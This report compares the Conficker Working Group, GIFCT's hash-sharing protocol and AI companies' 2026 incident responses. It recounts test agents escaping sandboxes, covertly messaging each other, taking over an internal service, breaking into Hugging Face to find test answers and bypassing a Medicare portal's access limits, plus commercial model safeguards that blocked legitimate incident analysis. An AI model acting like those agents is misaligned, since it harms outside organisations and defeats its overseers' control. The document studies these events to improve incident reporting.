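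A missed name could reach fewer machines once they were running the new version. Machines running the older versions tried every name on the list, so one missed name could reach all of them, but the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 each day. If each machine chose its 500 at random, one missed name would reach 1% of the machines that day, and the author would need a missed name every day for 69 days to reach half of them. But these machines could also pass updates directly to one another, so reaching a few might have been enough. Some members suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy to keep them busy.

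Newspapers and television predicted trouble on 1 April, but nothing happened. The Rendon Group reports that the working group blocked every domain name that day. This is hard to reconcile with its account of registries that declined to help, although the worm's author would still have had to find and use a name that was left unblocked.

### A group that could not give orders

The group began as an email list that the Shadowserver Foundation, a volunteer security organisation, set up on 28 January. Nearly everyone on it knew each other from earlier work against malicious software. This helped the group start quickly, since members already knew whom to trust with sensitive findings, but it left people out. One researcher who joined more than a month later said that "nobody invited us". Another worked outside the official group for over a month while staying in regular contact with several members.

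By late March the list had at least 300 people on it. Self-management strained at that size, as Provan and Kenis would have expected. Members could no longer make major decisions on the main list, and some worried that the worm's author was reading it. They split into subgroups for analysing the worm, registering names, managing the sinkhole data and dealing with the press, and later added one for cleaning up infected machines. About a dozen people formed a core group that made the main decisions.

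T. J. Campana of Microsoft led the core group at first, and Rodney Joffe of Neustar later took over. They guided members towards consensus and settled disputes, but could not give orders. One member said "we couldn't force anyone to do anything", because people would have quit. The group had no procedure agreed in advance, like the protocol online platforms later wrote for terrorist attacks, so it had to work out who did what during the emergency.

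ICANN had more influence than anyone else in the group. It had contracts with the registries for generic domain endings, and it waived a fee that those contracts would otherwise have imposed. It had only its contacts and standing to influence the country registries. Piscitello, who worked on security at ICANN, wrote that the registries volunteered and that the group made no decisions about contracts. ICANN has since created a formal process for generic registries to request a waiver during a security threat.

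Costs fell on whoever happened to control the relevant resource, and nobody evened them out.

| Cost | Who bore it |
|---|---|
| Buying the first names | Support Intelligence, later with help from Microsoft, Symantec and others |
| Registration fees | ICANN, which waived them, and most registrars, which charged nothing |
| Blocking names and checking for existing owners | The registries, without compensation |
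| Storing the sinkhole data | Georgia Tech, which diverted resources from other security work |
| Analysing the worm | Security companies and researchers, including SRI International with US government funding |
| Daily coordination | Members' employers, and members themselves on nights and weekends |

Georgia Tech held the data because competing companies saw it as neutral ground. The data showed which organisations had infected machines, so someone could use it to sell them repair services or to attack them. Members therefore signed agreements on access. The group found publicity harder to control. Members agreed not to speak publicly until the joint announcement, but some spoke to reporters anyway. This annoyed others, who suspected them of claiming credit for everyone's work, but the group had no way to penalise them.

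Participants also differed over how long to continue. Nearly all the country registries agreed, with varying enthusiasm, to keep blocking names until the end of 2009. Some later said they would stop blocking the names used by the new version, and some complained about the time they had spent on the work. The core volunteers were tired too. When The Rendon Group asked members what advice they would have given themselves a year earlier, the most common answer was to prepare for a longer effort. One member thought Zeus, a botnet criminals used to steal money, had grown so large because everyone was working on Conficker.

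Several members thought that a few paid staff, five at most, could have handled the daily tasks and might have prevented some of the mistakes in March. The staff would have formed a secretariat much like the Frontier Model Forum's, and volunteers would still have done most of the technical work. No one recommended a permanent organisation to handle every threat, since each threat would need different people. ICANN, however, proposed a standing centre in 2010 to coordinate responses to attacks on the domain name system.

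### What the blocking achieved

All but one of the members interviewed considered the group at least a qualified success in stopping Conficker's author from using the botnet for a major attack. But nobody knows whether the author planned one. The press coverage may have scared the author off, and some members thought the author had not tried very hard.

Conficker's author did get some use out of the botnet. In the second week of April 2009, machines running the new version passed one another an update without using the domain names. The update installed a spam program and fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the fake software, at $50 to $100 each. Most of them probably didn't get it through Conficker, because only about a million internet addresses showed signs of the new version that month, and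 few of their owners can have paid. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people associated with the scheme.

The group did better with the millions of machines still running the older versions, most of which could get instructions only through domain names. The worm's author is not known to have reached those machines again after the mistakes in March, so the volunteers' blocking protected most of the botnet's victims from further instructions.

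Governments contributed little to the group's work. The FBI attended the Atlanta meeting and government money supported SRI's analysis, so one member exaggerated in describing the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". The main complaint was that information flowed only one way. Officials read members' posts on the mailing lists, and members found their research repeated word for word in classified briefings without credit. The US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, joined the lists only in mid-March.

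### Why nobody repaired the machines

Members called the clean-up an "absolute failure". Asghari and colleagues later measured it using the group's sinkhole data from February 2009 to September 2014. They found that infections in most countries kept rising until around the end of 2010, long after the group had taken control of the domain names. The number of infected machines then fell by about 37% a year in the median country. Nearly a million machines were still contacting the sinkholes after six years.

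By then several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help internet providers and their customers remove infections. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that those with centres cleaned up no faster than the others, though with so few centres, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Other national differences mattered far more. Computing development and software piracy together explained 78% of the variation in peak infection rates, after adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with pirated copies often turn off automatic updates, so they miss the patches.

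Blocking was feasible because relatively few organizations controlled the domain names. Three companies could block every name on the first version's lists, and even the 50,000 names went through about a hundred registries that ICANN could contact. The infected machines, however, belonged to millions of people whom the group could not identify. It had their internet addresses, but only an internet provider could match an address to a customer. Similarly, an AI company can close an account on its own servers but can't repair copies of a model that people have downloaded.

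The owners also had little reason to act. Conficker used few of a computer's resources, so most victims probably noticed nothing, and any attack from their machines would have hurt someone else. Providers had to pay for the calls and technical support, but the benefit went mostly to the rest of the internet. Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers repeatedly ignored their warnings and others soon caught the worm again.

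Even if the group's researchers had found another way to send a repair program, running it on a computer without the owner's permission could have been a crime. Joffe complained publicly that laws against hackers also stopped defenders from releasing the equivalent of a vaccine. The restriction had some merit, because a faulty repair could disable a machine in a hospital, and Conficker had infected computers connected to medical equipment.

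Clean-up was also badly suited to volunteers. It took years of phone calls and repeat visits, and nobody could ever declare it finished. Blocking, by contrast, came with a list each morning and a deadline, and everyone could see by the next day whether it had worked. In February, some members had believed they only needed to hold off the worm's author until Microsoft's patch and antivirus software dealt with the infections. The group formed its clean-up subgroup only after 1 April, and the subgroup lacked the money and authority to do much.

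The success of the blocking may have made repair even less likely. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some providers saw a botnet without a controller as too small a threat to justify the expense. But the machines remained vulnerable to other attackers. In late 2014, about 15% of the internet addresses with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous infection, also had Conficker. The figure was 6% when the researchers compared the addresses day by day.

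## The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism and its incident protocol

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a standing body whose members, unlike the Conficker volunteers, agree on emergency procedures in advance. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube formed it on 26 June 2017, according to GIFCT's *About Our Leadership*, and it has operated as an independent non-profit since 2020. Its members compete for users and advertising, but they warn each other about terrorist videos, images and documents, and each member decides for itself what to remove.

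### How a hash travels

GIFCT's main tool is a shared database of hashes, the fingerprints that software computes from a file. Ordinary hashes would miss altered copies, so GIFCT relies on perceptual hashes, which stay similar when two images look similar. In a simple version, software shrinks a picture to 64 squares and records a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. A slightly blurred copy might differ from the original in 5 of the 64 digits, whereas an unrelated picture would typically differ in about 32. A platform that counts anything within 10 digits as a match will catch the blurred copy. If it raises the limit to 20, it will catch more heavily edited copies but also wrongly match more unrelated pictures.

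Suppose moderators at a video site find a terrorist recruitment film.

1. They check that it breaks the site's own rules and fits GIFCT's taxonomy, a published list of the kinds of content that belong in the database.
2. The site's software computes a hash from the film. The hash identifies neither the site nor the user who posted the film, and recipients can't easily reconstruct the film from it.
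3. The site adds the hash to the database with a label, in this case "terrorist recruitment and instruction".
4. Other members compare the hash with files on their own services. They don't receive the film, and nothing happens automatically on their platforms.
5. A member that finds a match applies its own terms of service. It can remove the film, send it to a moderator or leave it up, and it can record in the database whether it agrees with the label.

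In its annual report for 2024, GIFCT (2025) counted about 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, mostly images. That is between five and six hashes per item, presumably in part because people keep posting altered versions.

### Christchurch

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook said the first user report came 12 minutes after the stream ended. In the first 24 hours, it removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million during upload. It removed the other 300,000 or so, about one in five, after they had been posted.

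The hash database already existed, but its rules covered only material from groups on the UN's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and the gunman was a white supremacist acting alone. Without an agreed procedure, members created a separate label for his video and, by Facebook's count, shared hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions.

By using the UN list, the companies had also avoided an argument about who counts as a terrorist. Chris Meserole, who then studied terrorism at the Brookings Institution and now runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Vice in *Facebook Went to War Against White Supremacist Terror After Christchurch* that blocking white nationalist groups had political consequences that blocking jihadist groups did not. Those consequences could easily have stalled a rule broad enough to cover Christchurch. The companies avoided much of this problem by writing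 a rule that applied to a type of event and didn't mention ideology.

### The Content Incident Protocol

They called the new procedure the Content Incident Protocol. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) gives the four conditions for activating it:

- A terrorist attack or other mass violence is under way.
- The attacker or an accomplice has streamed or recorded it.
- The video shows murder or attempted murder.
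- The video is on a member's platform, or is so widely available that it will inevitably reach one.

Someone can check most of this by watching the video and reading the news, without knowing anything about the killer's politics.

GIFCT's staff and members start exchanging information before they know whether an attack meets the conditions for activating the protocol. GIFCT's Operating Board, which includes the founding companies, formally decides whether to activate it, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity*. GIFCT then alerts every member and the government of the affected country, and members can add hashes of the attacker's material to the database. According to GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol*, the protocol ends when members confirm that the volume of content has noticeably fallen. A debrief follows.

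The published procedure sets no deadline for any of these steps. It also doesn't require a member to contribute a hash, search for matches or remove what it finds.

GIFCT rarely used the protocol at first. By June 2022 it had contacted members about more than 270 attacks in 41 countries but had activated the protocol only three times, for the attacks in Halle, Germany; Glendale, Arizona; and Buffalo, New York.

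### Buffalo

On 14 May 2022, a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch, a service owned by Amazon. Twitch said it cut off the stream less than two minutes after the violence began. GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 p.m., nearly two and a half hours after the shooting started, and ended it at 6:31 p.m. the next day.

| | Christchurch, 2019 | Buffalo, 2022 |
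|---|---|---|
| Procedure agreed beforehand | None | Content Incident Protocol |
| Live stream | Ran for 17 minutes | Cut off within two minutes of the first violence |
| Distinct items hashed | More than 800 videos | About 130 videos and 740 images in just under 26 hours |
| Copies removed | About 1.5 million by Facebook alone in 24 hours | GIFCT gave no total |

The protocol explains only part of Buffalo's apparently better result in this comparison. Twitch stopped the stream before GIFCT activated the protocol, which left less footage to copy. The two counts of videos also come from different organisations and may cover different lengths of time. GIFCT cautioned that its figure of 870 items does not measure how many people saw the footage or how often it was uploaded.

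The protocol did give members a common list of hashes while copies were still spreading. Without it, each platform would have had to find all 870 versions on its own. But formal activation took two and a half hours, and anyone who recorded the stream could post it well before then.

Some of the worst spread occurred on sites outside GIFCT. The New York Times reported that one copy on Streamable, a video-hosting site that was not then a member, had more than three million views before it came down. People could post links to such a copy on Facebook or Twitter, where the hashes could not detect them because a link contains no image to match.

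GIFCT acknowledged this gap in its debrief. In 2021 it had announced that it would add hashes of web addresses and of attackers' manifestos in PDF form, but neither was ready when the Buffalo attack happened, and it hoped to finish that summer. At the end of 2024 the database held about 200 text items from PDFs, and GIFCT's breakdown of the contents listed no web addresses.

GIFCT's other response is to recruit more platforms, such as Streamable, which joined in 2024. This works for companies that lack staff or expertise. A site that tolerates terrorist videos has no reason to apply, and GIFCT couldn't admit it because members must publicly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity.

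### Why members could act quickly

The protocol places very little burden on its members. A platform that has already found and deleted a video can compute its hash in moments, and the hash gives a competitor nothing to sell. In the example of the six firms, the burden of sharing would be close to zero, so even an impatient company would take part. Because the attack is already public, a platform that warns the others also admits little that reporters won't soon find out.

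The common format also helps. Members can use each other's hashes in their own software immediately, whereas a company that receives a jailbreak under the AI developers' sharing agreement still has to test it on its own models and devise a fix. The conditions for activation are also fairly concrete, so members don't have to debate whether an attack is serious enough while the video spreads.

GIFCT members don't have to agree on what to delete. This makes the arrangement acceptable to companies with different rules, but it also means that GIFCT can only help willing platforms remove a video faster, not make reluctant ones act.

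In 2025 GIFCT replaced the protocol and two lesser alert levels with three new types of activation, which GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* describes.

| Type | When it applies | Activations in 2026, to 2 October |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator Content Incident | The attacker or an accomplice produced material about the attack | 7 |
| Digital Footprint Incident | The attacker had a significant online presence but produced no media during the attack | 6 |
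| Incident Advisory | The facts are very unclear, or the event has no obvious end | 8 |

Only the first type opens the database to hashes of an attacker's material. The 21 activations match GIFCT's count from 2019 to the end of 2024. Much of the increase probably comes from the wider conditions, especially for advisories, which GIFCT describes as intentionally flexible. The drawback of this flexibility is that moderators, who had good reason to stop other work for an alert that came about once a year, may treat one that comes every two weeks as routine.

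### Who pays and who governs

Members contributed $3,207,500 to GIFCT in 2024, and it spent $3,305,731. Its budget is about the size of the Frontier Model Forum's, though it has many more members. GIFCT suggests a contribution based on each company's revenue. Companies at the leadership level give more than $750,000, while ordinary members voluntarily give less. If the three companies then on the board each gave at least $750,000, they supplied at least 70% of the contributions.

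A small platform can therefore use the database without paying for it, which is close to what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. The large companies have reason to accept this because links to terrorist videos hosted on small sites soon appear on their own platforms, and because funding the organisation gives them influence over it.

GIFCT spent only $183,753, under 6% of its total spending, directly on incident response and the hash database. It spent $489,000 on a research network based at King's College London and $1.1 million on supporting members. This is a limited form of pooled funding, since it pays for joint research and advice. Members still pay for their own moderators and matching software, which must cost far more.

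The founders' control of the board has drawn criticism. A human rights assessment that GIFCT commissioned and published in 2021 recommended seats for other companies, and GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee gave the same advice. The board changed its rules in 2024. In December 2025, GIFCT (2025) announced that members had elected Discord and Twitch for the following year, leaving the founders with three of the five seats. In November 2026, GIFCT (2026) said it was opening another elected seat, so the founders could lose their majority if members fill all three elected seats. GIFCT had not yet announced the election results.

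The advisory committee includes officials from six governments, the European Union and the United Nations, but most of its members come from civil society, according to GIFCT's *Governance*. The committee can advise the board but not overrule it. GIFCT is now replacing the committee with a more flexible advisory body.

GIFCT has most influence over companies when they apply to join. An applicant must ban terrorist activity, handle users' reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and commit publicly to respecting human rights. While working towards membership in 2024, four platforms published their first transparency report, four made the human rights commitment and two tightened their rules on terrorism. Some might have made these changes anyway, but the timing suggests that they were willing to do some extra work to get access to GIFCT's tools. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025*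 (2026) reported that it admitted a record seven platforms in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic. By November 2026, GIFCT had 44 members.

A founding company is harder to discipline. In August 2024, BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility* relayed a Sunday Times report that members believed the board seat held by X, formerly Twitter, undermined GIFCT's credibility because of material on the platform from the Palestinian militant group Hamas. X had left the board by the time GIFCT published its 2024 report, but that report still listed X among the companies using or joining the hash database.

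### Who checks the hashes

A hash carries no information about why someone posted a video, so the same clip matches whether a propagandist or a human rights investigator uploads it. Verfassungsblog's *The moderation of extremist content is prone to error* (2022) argues that rules against extremist content often also lead to the removal of human rights documentation, counterspeech and art. The article is about moderation in general, but a shared database could spread one company's mistake to many others.

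The risk depends partly on what is in the database. At the end of 2024, 91% of hashes had a label for the kind of behaviour involved, and 76% of those labels, covering roughly 1.6 million hashes, were for glorifying terrorist acts. Moderators can usually recognise a filmed murder, but they may well disagree about whether a song or a portrait of a dead fighter glorifies terrorism.

GIFCT replies that a match never triggers automatic removal, and that its taxonomy covers severe content on which members strongly agree. Both points have some merit, but a small platform with three moderators may delete every match because it lacks the time to review them. A user who wins an appeal on one platform must appeal again on the next. The requirement that members handle appeals helps, but users can make a good case only if they know why their post was removed.

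Members could catch more errors by checking one another's entries, but by the end of 2024 they had commented on only about 2% of hashes, almost always to agree. Their agreement is weak evidence that the other 98% are correct, since members may comment mainly on clear cases.

A working group's handbook from GIFCT (2023) covered human rights indicators for incident response. In 2024, researchers from START, an American terrorism research consortium, led a review of the database's rules and use, with members and experts from six government and civil society organisations. But GIFCT has not published an outside audit that compares a sample of hashes with the original files.

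Such an audit could be small. If 2% of the hashes in the database, or 46,000, were wrong, a random sample of 1,000 would estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. Getting the files would be difficult because GIFCT doesn't store them, and the companies that do must delete them after a set period to comply with privacy law. A member may withdraw a hash once its file is gone, but it doesn't have to.

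## How AI companies handled the incidents of 2026

AI developers had no emergency procedure like GIFCT's in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. More incidents came to light over the next few months, and in most cases the company involved decided what to disclose and when. OpenAI and Anthropic coordinated in December, but on a discovery that was not embarrassing for either company.

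### The July intrusion

OpenAI explained in a technical report on 26 August that it had been measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran the models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, and switched off some safeguards to find the limits of their ability. The agents escaped a test environment that OpenAI had intended to be sealed, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. An unreleased research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling with its usual safeguards, played a smaller part.

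*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, between 9 and 13 July. The agents took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face said they took no user data, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, but it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure as a precaution.

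The two companies' accounts give this sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to the cyber test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, and takes it offline |
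| 6–7 July | OpenAI reports the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software, and resumes its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has contained an attack by an unknown AI agent and told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
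| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face realise that they are investigating the same incident. OpenAI begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection almost by accident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so that Hugging Face could cancel some of its credentials, which OpenAI's agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Its evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI was investigating. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) called this exchange his favourite detail.

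By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week. The delay probably did Hugging Face little further harm, because it had already shut the agents out. But other agents were still running at OpenAI, and on 19 July some of them took control of more of its research systems. If the companies had compared evidence when they spoke on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped its tests before that happened.

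OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue mattered more, because it came two weeks before the break-in. Staff knew that agents were using an internal service to pass messages and move around the network. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the messages were, even after the outage in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) added that OpenAI's training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

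OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect something worrying. OpenAI expects the staff on call to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI was judging its own system against an attack it had already studied. Still, the best chance to prevent the intrusion was inside OpenAI, and no coordinating body could have used it without access to the company's alerts.

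### What everyone else learned

OpenAI directly informed the companies whose systems its agents had used. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also accessed four accounts on four other services during the intrusion, and that it was notifying the services' owners. It worked with JFrog on repairs and hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings. OpenAI did not mention the Frontier Model Forum or any other industry body in its account of its response.

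The Frontier Model Forum's members may have received a warning through their confidential channel, since the intrusion seems to fit their information-sharing agreement, which covers models that can attack computer networks or act autonomously. But the Forum had publicly listed nothing about the intrusion by 10 September, although it published a paper on AI agents and biological tools on 31 July. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for OpenAI to explain how the hack had happened. At least some of the industry was evidently relying on OpenAI's public statements.

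Hugging Face does not belong to the Forum, so it could not have used the channel that week. It also had a problem that several developers could have solved together. When it asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

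OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models under a programme for trusted security teams. It would be better for companies to get this approval before an attack, and to get it once instead of applying to each developer. A secretariat could keep a list of verified responders cheaply, and each developer could still decide what to allow them. The main danger is an attacker getting onto the list, so somebody would have to check applicants and review their access.

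Other organisations responded after the emergency was over. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a post-mortem before the end of July, which Hugging Face's responders reviewed. On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a defensive coalition with 37 founding members, including Hugging Face and Microsoft. Forkast reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had declined to join. An AI agent had attacked one of the members, and the company that had been running the agent was not in the alliance.

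### A review with limits

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to examine its models' behaviour. Their analysis was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report. According to the security blog Breached.Company (2026), they worked on site and took no payment. This avoids the worry about companies paying their own evaluators, but it means relying on evaluators who can afford to work for nothing.

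But OpenAI asked the reviewers to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week includes the attack but excludes the decision of 27 June, the response to the outage and the six days after the attack when OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own tests. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of why its staff acted as they did. A coordinating body could stop companies from choosing their own dates by fixing a minimum scope for such reviews in advance, for instance from the first relevant alert to the last notification.

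OpenAI also decided for itself what to shut down. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August it paused internal uses of Astra, a more capable model it planned to release, where those uses did not meet new security standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. OpenAI took these costly steps without a common rule for when to stop or when it could safely resume.

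### The Medicare portal

OpenAI searched for similar incidents and found an earlier one. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. After being denied access to some information, the agent found a way around the restriction and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

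The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach 83 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents tabled in parliament to establish what happened during the delay.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI had recorded it but not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
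| The notice had not reached the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The first delay is the easiest to excuse, because OpenAI was reviewing billions of training and test runs. The second is much harder to excuse, because OpenAI had recorded what its agent did on a government server and still took at least four weeks to write an email about it. It then sent the email to an address where members of the public report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not see it for almost 36 hours.

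OpenAI had better ways to reach the government. Marles met Sam Altman earlier in September, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a news report. Altman may not have known about the portal by then. If he didn't, OpenAI had held a finding about a foreign government for weeks without telling him before he met one of that government's leaders.

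According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters he was deeply disappointed by the delay. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Unlike Hugging Face, Services Australia had not caught the intruder on its own, so it depended entirely on OpenAI to tell it.

### What counts as an incident

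After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic checked for incidents involving its own models. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations from a partner's test environment. The test instructions were based on a mistaken belief about whether the models had internet access, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*.

Anthropic had used AI agents to search 141,000 test transcripts, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, so Anthropic's first disclosure was fast but incomplete. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. OpenAI took longer to disclose the Medicare case and annoyed a government. Without an agreed deadline, or an agreed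 way to publish a partial account and correct it later, each company had to guess whether outsiders would more readily forgive an incomplete disclosure or a late one.

Outsiders also reported some of the incidents. In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted against "real people and organizations" during its tests (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). Outside investigators told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had used ten more websites as message boards, including a chemistry teacher's site. The agents had left comments on these sites but had not broken into them. OpenAI told ITPro that it was prioritizing cases with more serious effects on outsiders and was still examining lesser ones that resembled spam.

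OpenAI said that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. In September it introduced its own framework for tracking and disclosing such behaviour, and published six cases. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told CBS News that other developers might adopt similar practices, although the process remained "internal and voluntary" (*OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*).

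The six cases were a very small selection. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. Many were not public, and most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*.

The number of incidents depends heavily on how an incident is defined. In one set of adversarial tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a company that ran 200,000 such tests would record about 3,000 attempts, and a regulator that received a separate report on each would soon stop reading them. But if companies had to report only harm to outsiders, the alert of 27 June would probably not have qualified, because as far as the staff on call knew, agents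 had only misused an internal service.

Safety researchers use the term "near miss" for an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. A sensible compromise would be to report near misses in batches, with an immediate report only when a model has defeated a control the company was relying on. The June alert might have met that test, although someone at OpenAI would still have had to recognise that it did.

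### Australia's answer

The Australian government reviewed the Medicare case and on 10 November released 18 recommendations, all of which it accepted. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the three that bear most directly on reporting:

- **Time limits.** The government should consider mandatory reporting, within a set time, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that AI agents cause.
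- **Near misses.** It should explore protections that encourage companies to report near misses and vulnerabilities as well as incidents.
- **Limited use.** Those protections could resemble Australia's existing limits on how the government uses information that companies disclose about cyber incidents.

The government also announced that it would legislate to require frontier developers to notify it "rapidly" of incidents and to let a new regulator penalise those that did not. It has not said how many hours or days "rapidly" means, what counts as an incident, or which companies the law would cover.

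When the reporting period starts will matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose Australia chose a 72-hour limit. If the period began with the incident, OpenAI would have broken the law on 22 June, seven weeks before it recorded what had happened. If it began when the company discovered the incident, the report would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent it. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it chose to search its old records, and a company that searched less carefully would have had nothing to report.

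Limited-use protection partly corrects this by restricting how the authorities can use a voluntary disclosure against the company that made it. A company that searches its records and reports what it finds therefore risks less. A parliamentary committee recommended extending the existing protections in October, but the November announcement did not mention them. The review recommended considering criminal penalties for serious misconduct. If criminal penalties take effect before the protections are extended, a company's lawyers may advise its engineers to write down as little as possible.

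Such protection could also help voluntary channels. The Forum has warned that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. A company that could report a near miss to a regulator without much fear of punishment would have less reason to hide it from other developers, though it would still have to consider how its customers might react.

### The December statement on cryptography

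On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the statement. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said that the public faced no immediate threat. The weaknesses do not affect newer US standards, and each company brought forward its own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

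The companies were asking readers to trust them, because readers could not check the discovery without knowing what it was. Governments provided some confirmation. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the newer standards.

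Anthropic and OpenAI could do this without a coordinating body partly because neither had to admit a failure, as a company does when it reports a break-in. Reporting a mathematical discovery advertises a company's models. Both companies had also found weaknesses, so neither gave the other a commercial advantage by saying so.

Each company could also have spoiled the other's plan. If OpenAI had announced its finding alone, attackers would have known to look for a weakness, and reporters would have asked Anthropic what it knew. Two companies can easily police such an arrangement, because if one leaks, the other knows whom to blame. Companies would find it much harder to notice that a competitor has kept quiet about a failure in its own systems.

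The government probably did some of the work of a secretariat. It heard from both companies, could confirm their findings to allies, and had obvious ways to create problems for a company that published too early. The companies had also worked together in 2025, when they tested each other's models. They mainly had to agree on a text and a date, and each could pay for its own switch to the new standards.

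This method may not work for long. Another developer's model could find the same weaknesses, and that developer has not promised to keep quiet. The companies' silence about details also left room for speculation. Bitcoin fell sharply, even though the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Most of the repair depends on thousands of organisations replacing their cryptography, which neither company can do for them. The Conficker volunteers had the same difficulty with infected computers.

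### Proposals for a joint response body

Two older kinds of organisation could serve as models. A computer emergency response team receives reports of attacks and flaws, finds the people who can fix them and helps coordinate the repair. The US government paid for the first one, at an institute of Carnegie Mellon University, after a worm disrupted the early internet in 1988. The same institute started a team for security flaws in AI systems in 2023. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) does less during an emergency. It collects warnings from companies in one industry, removes identifying details and passes the warnings on. Members' dues usually pay for its staff.

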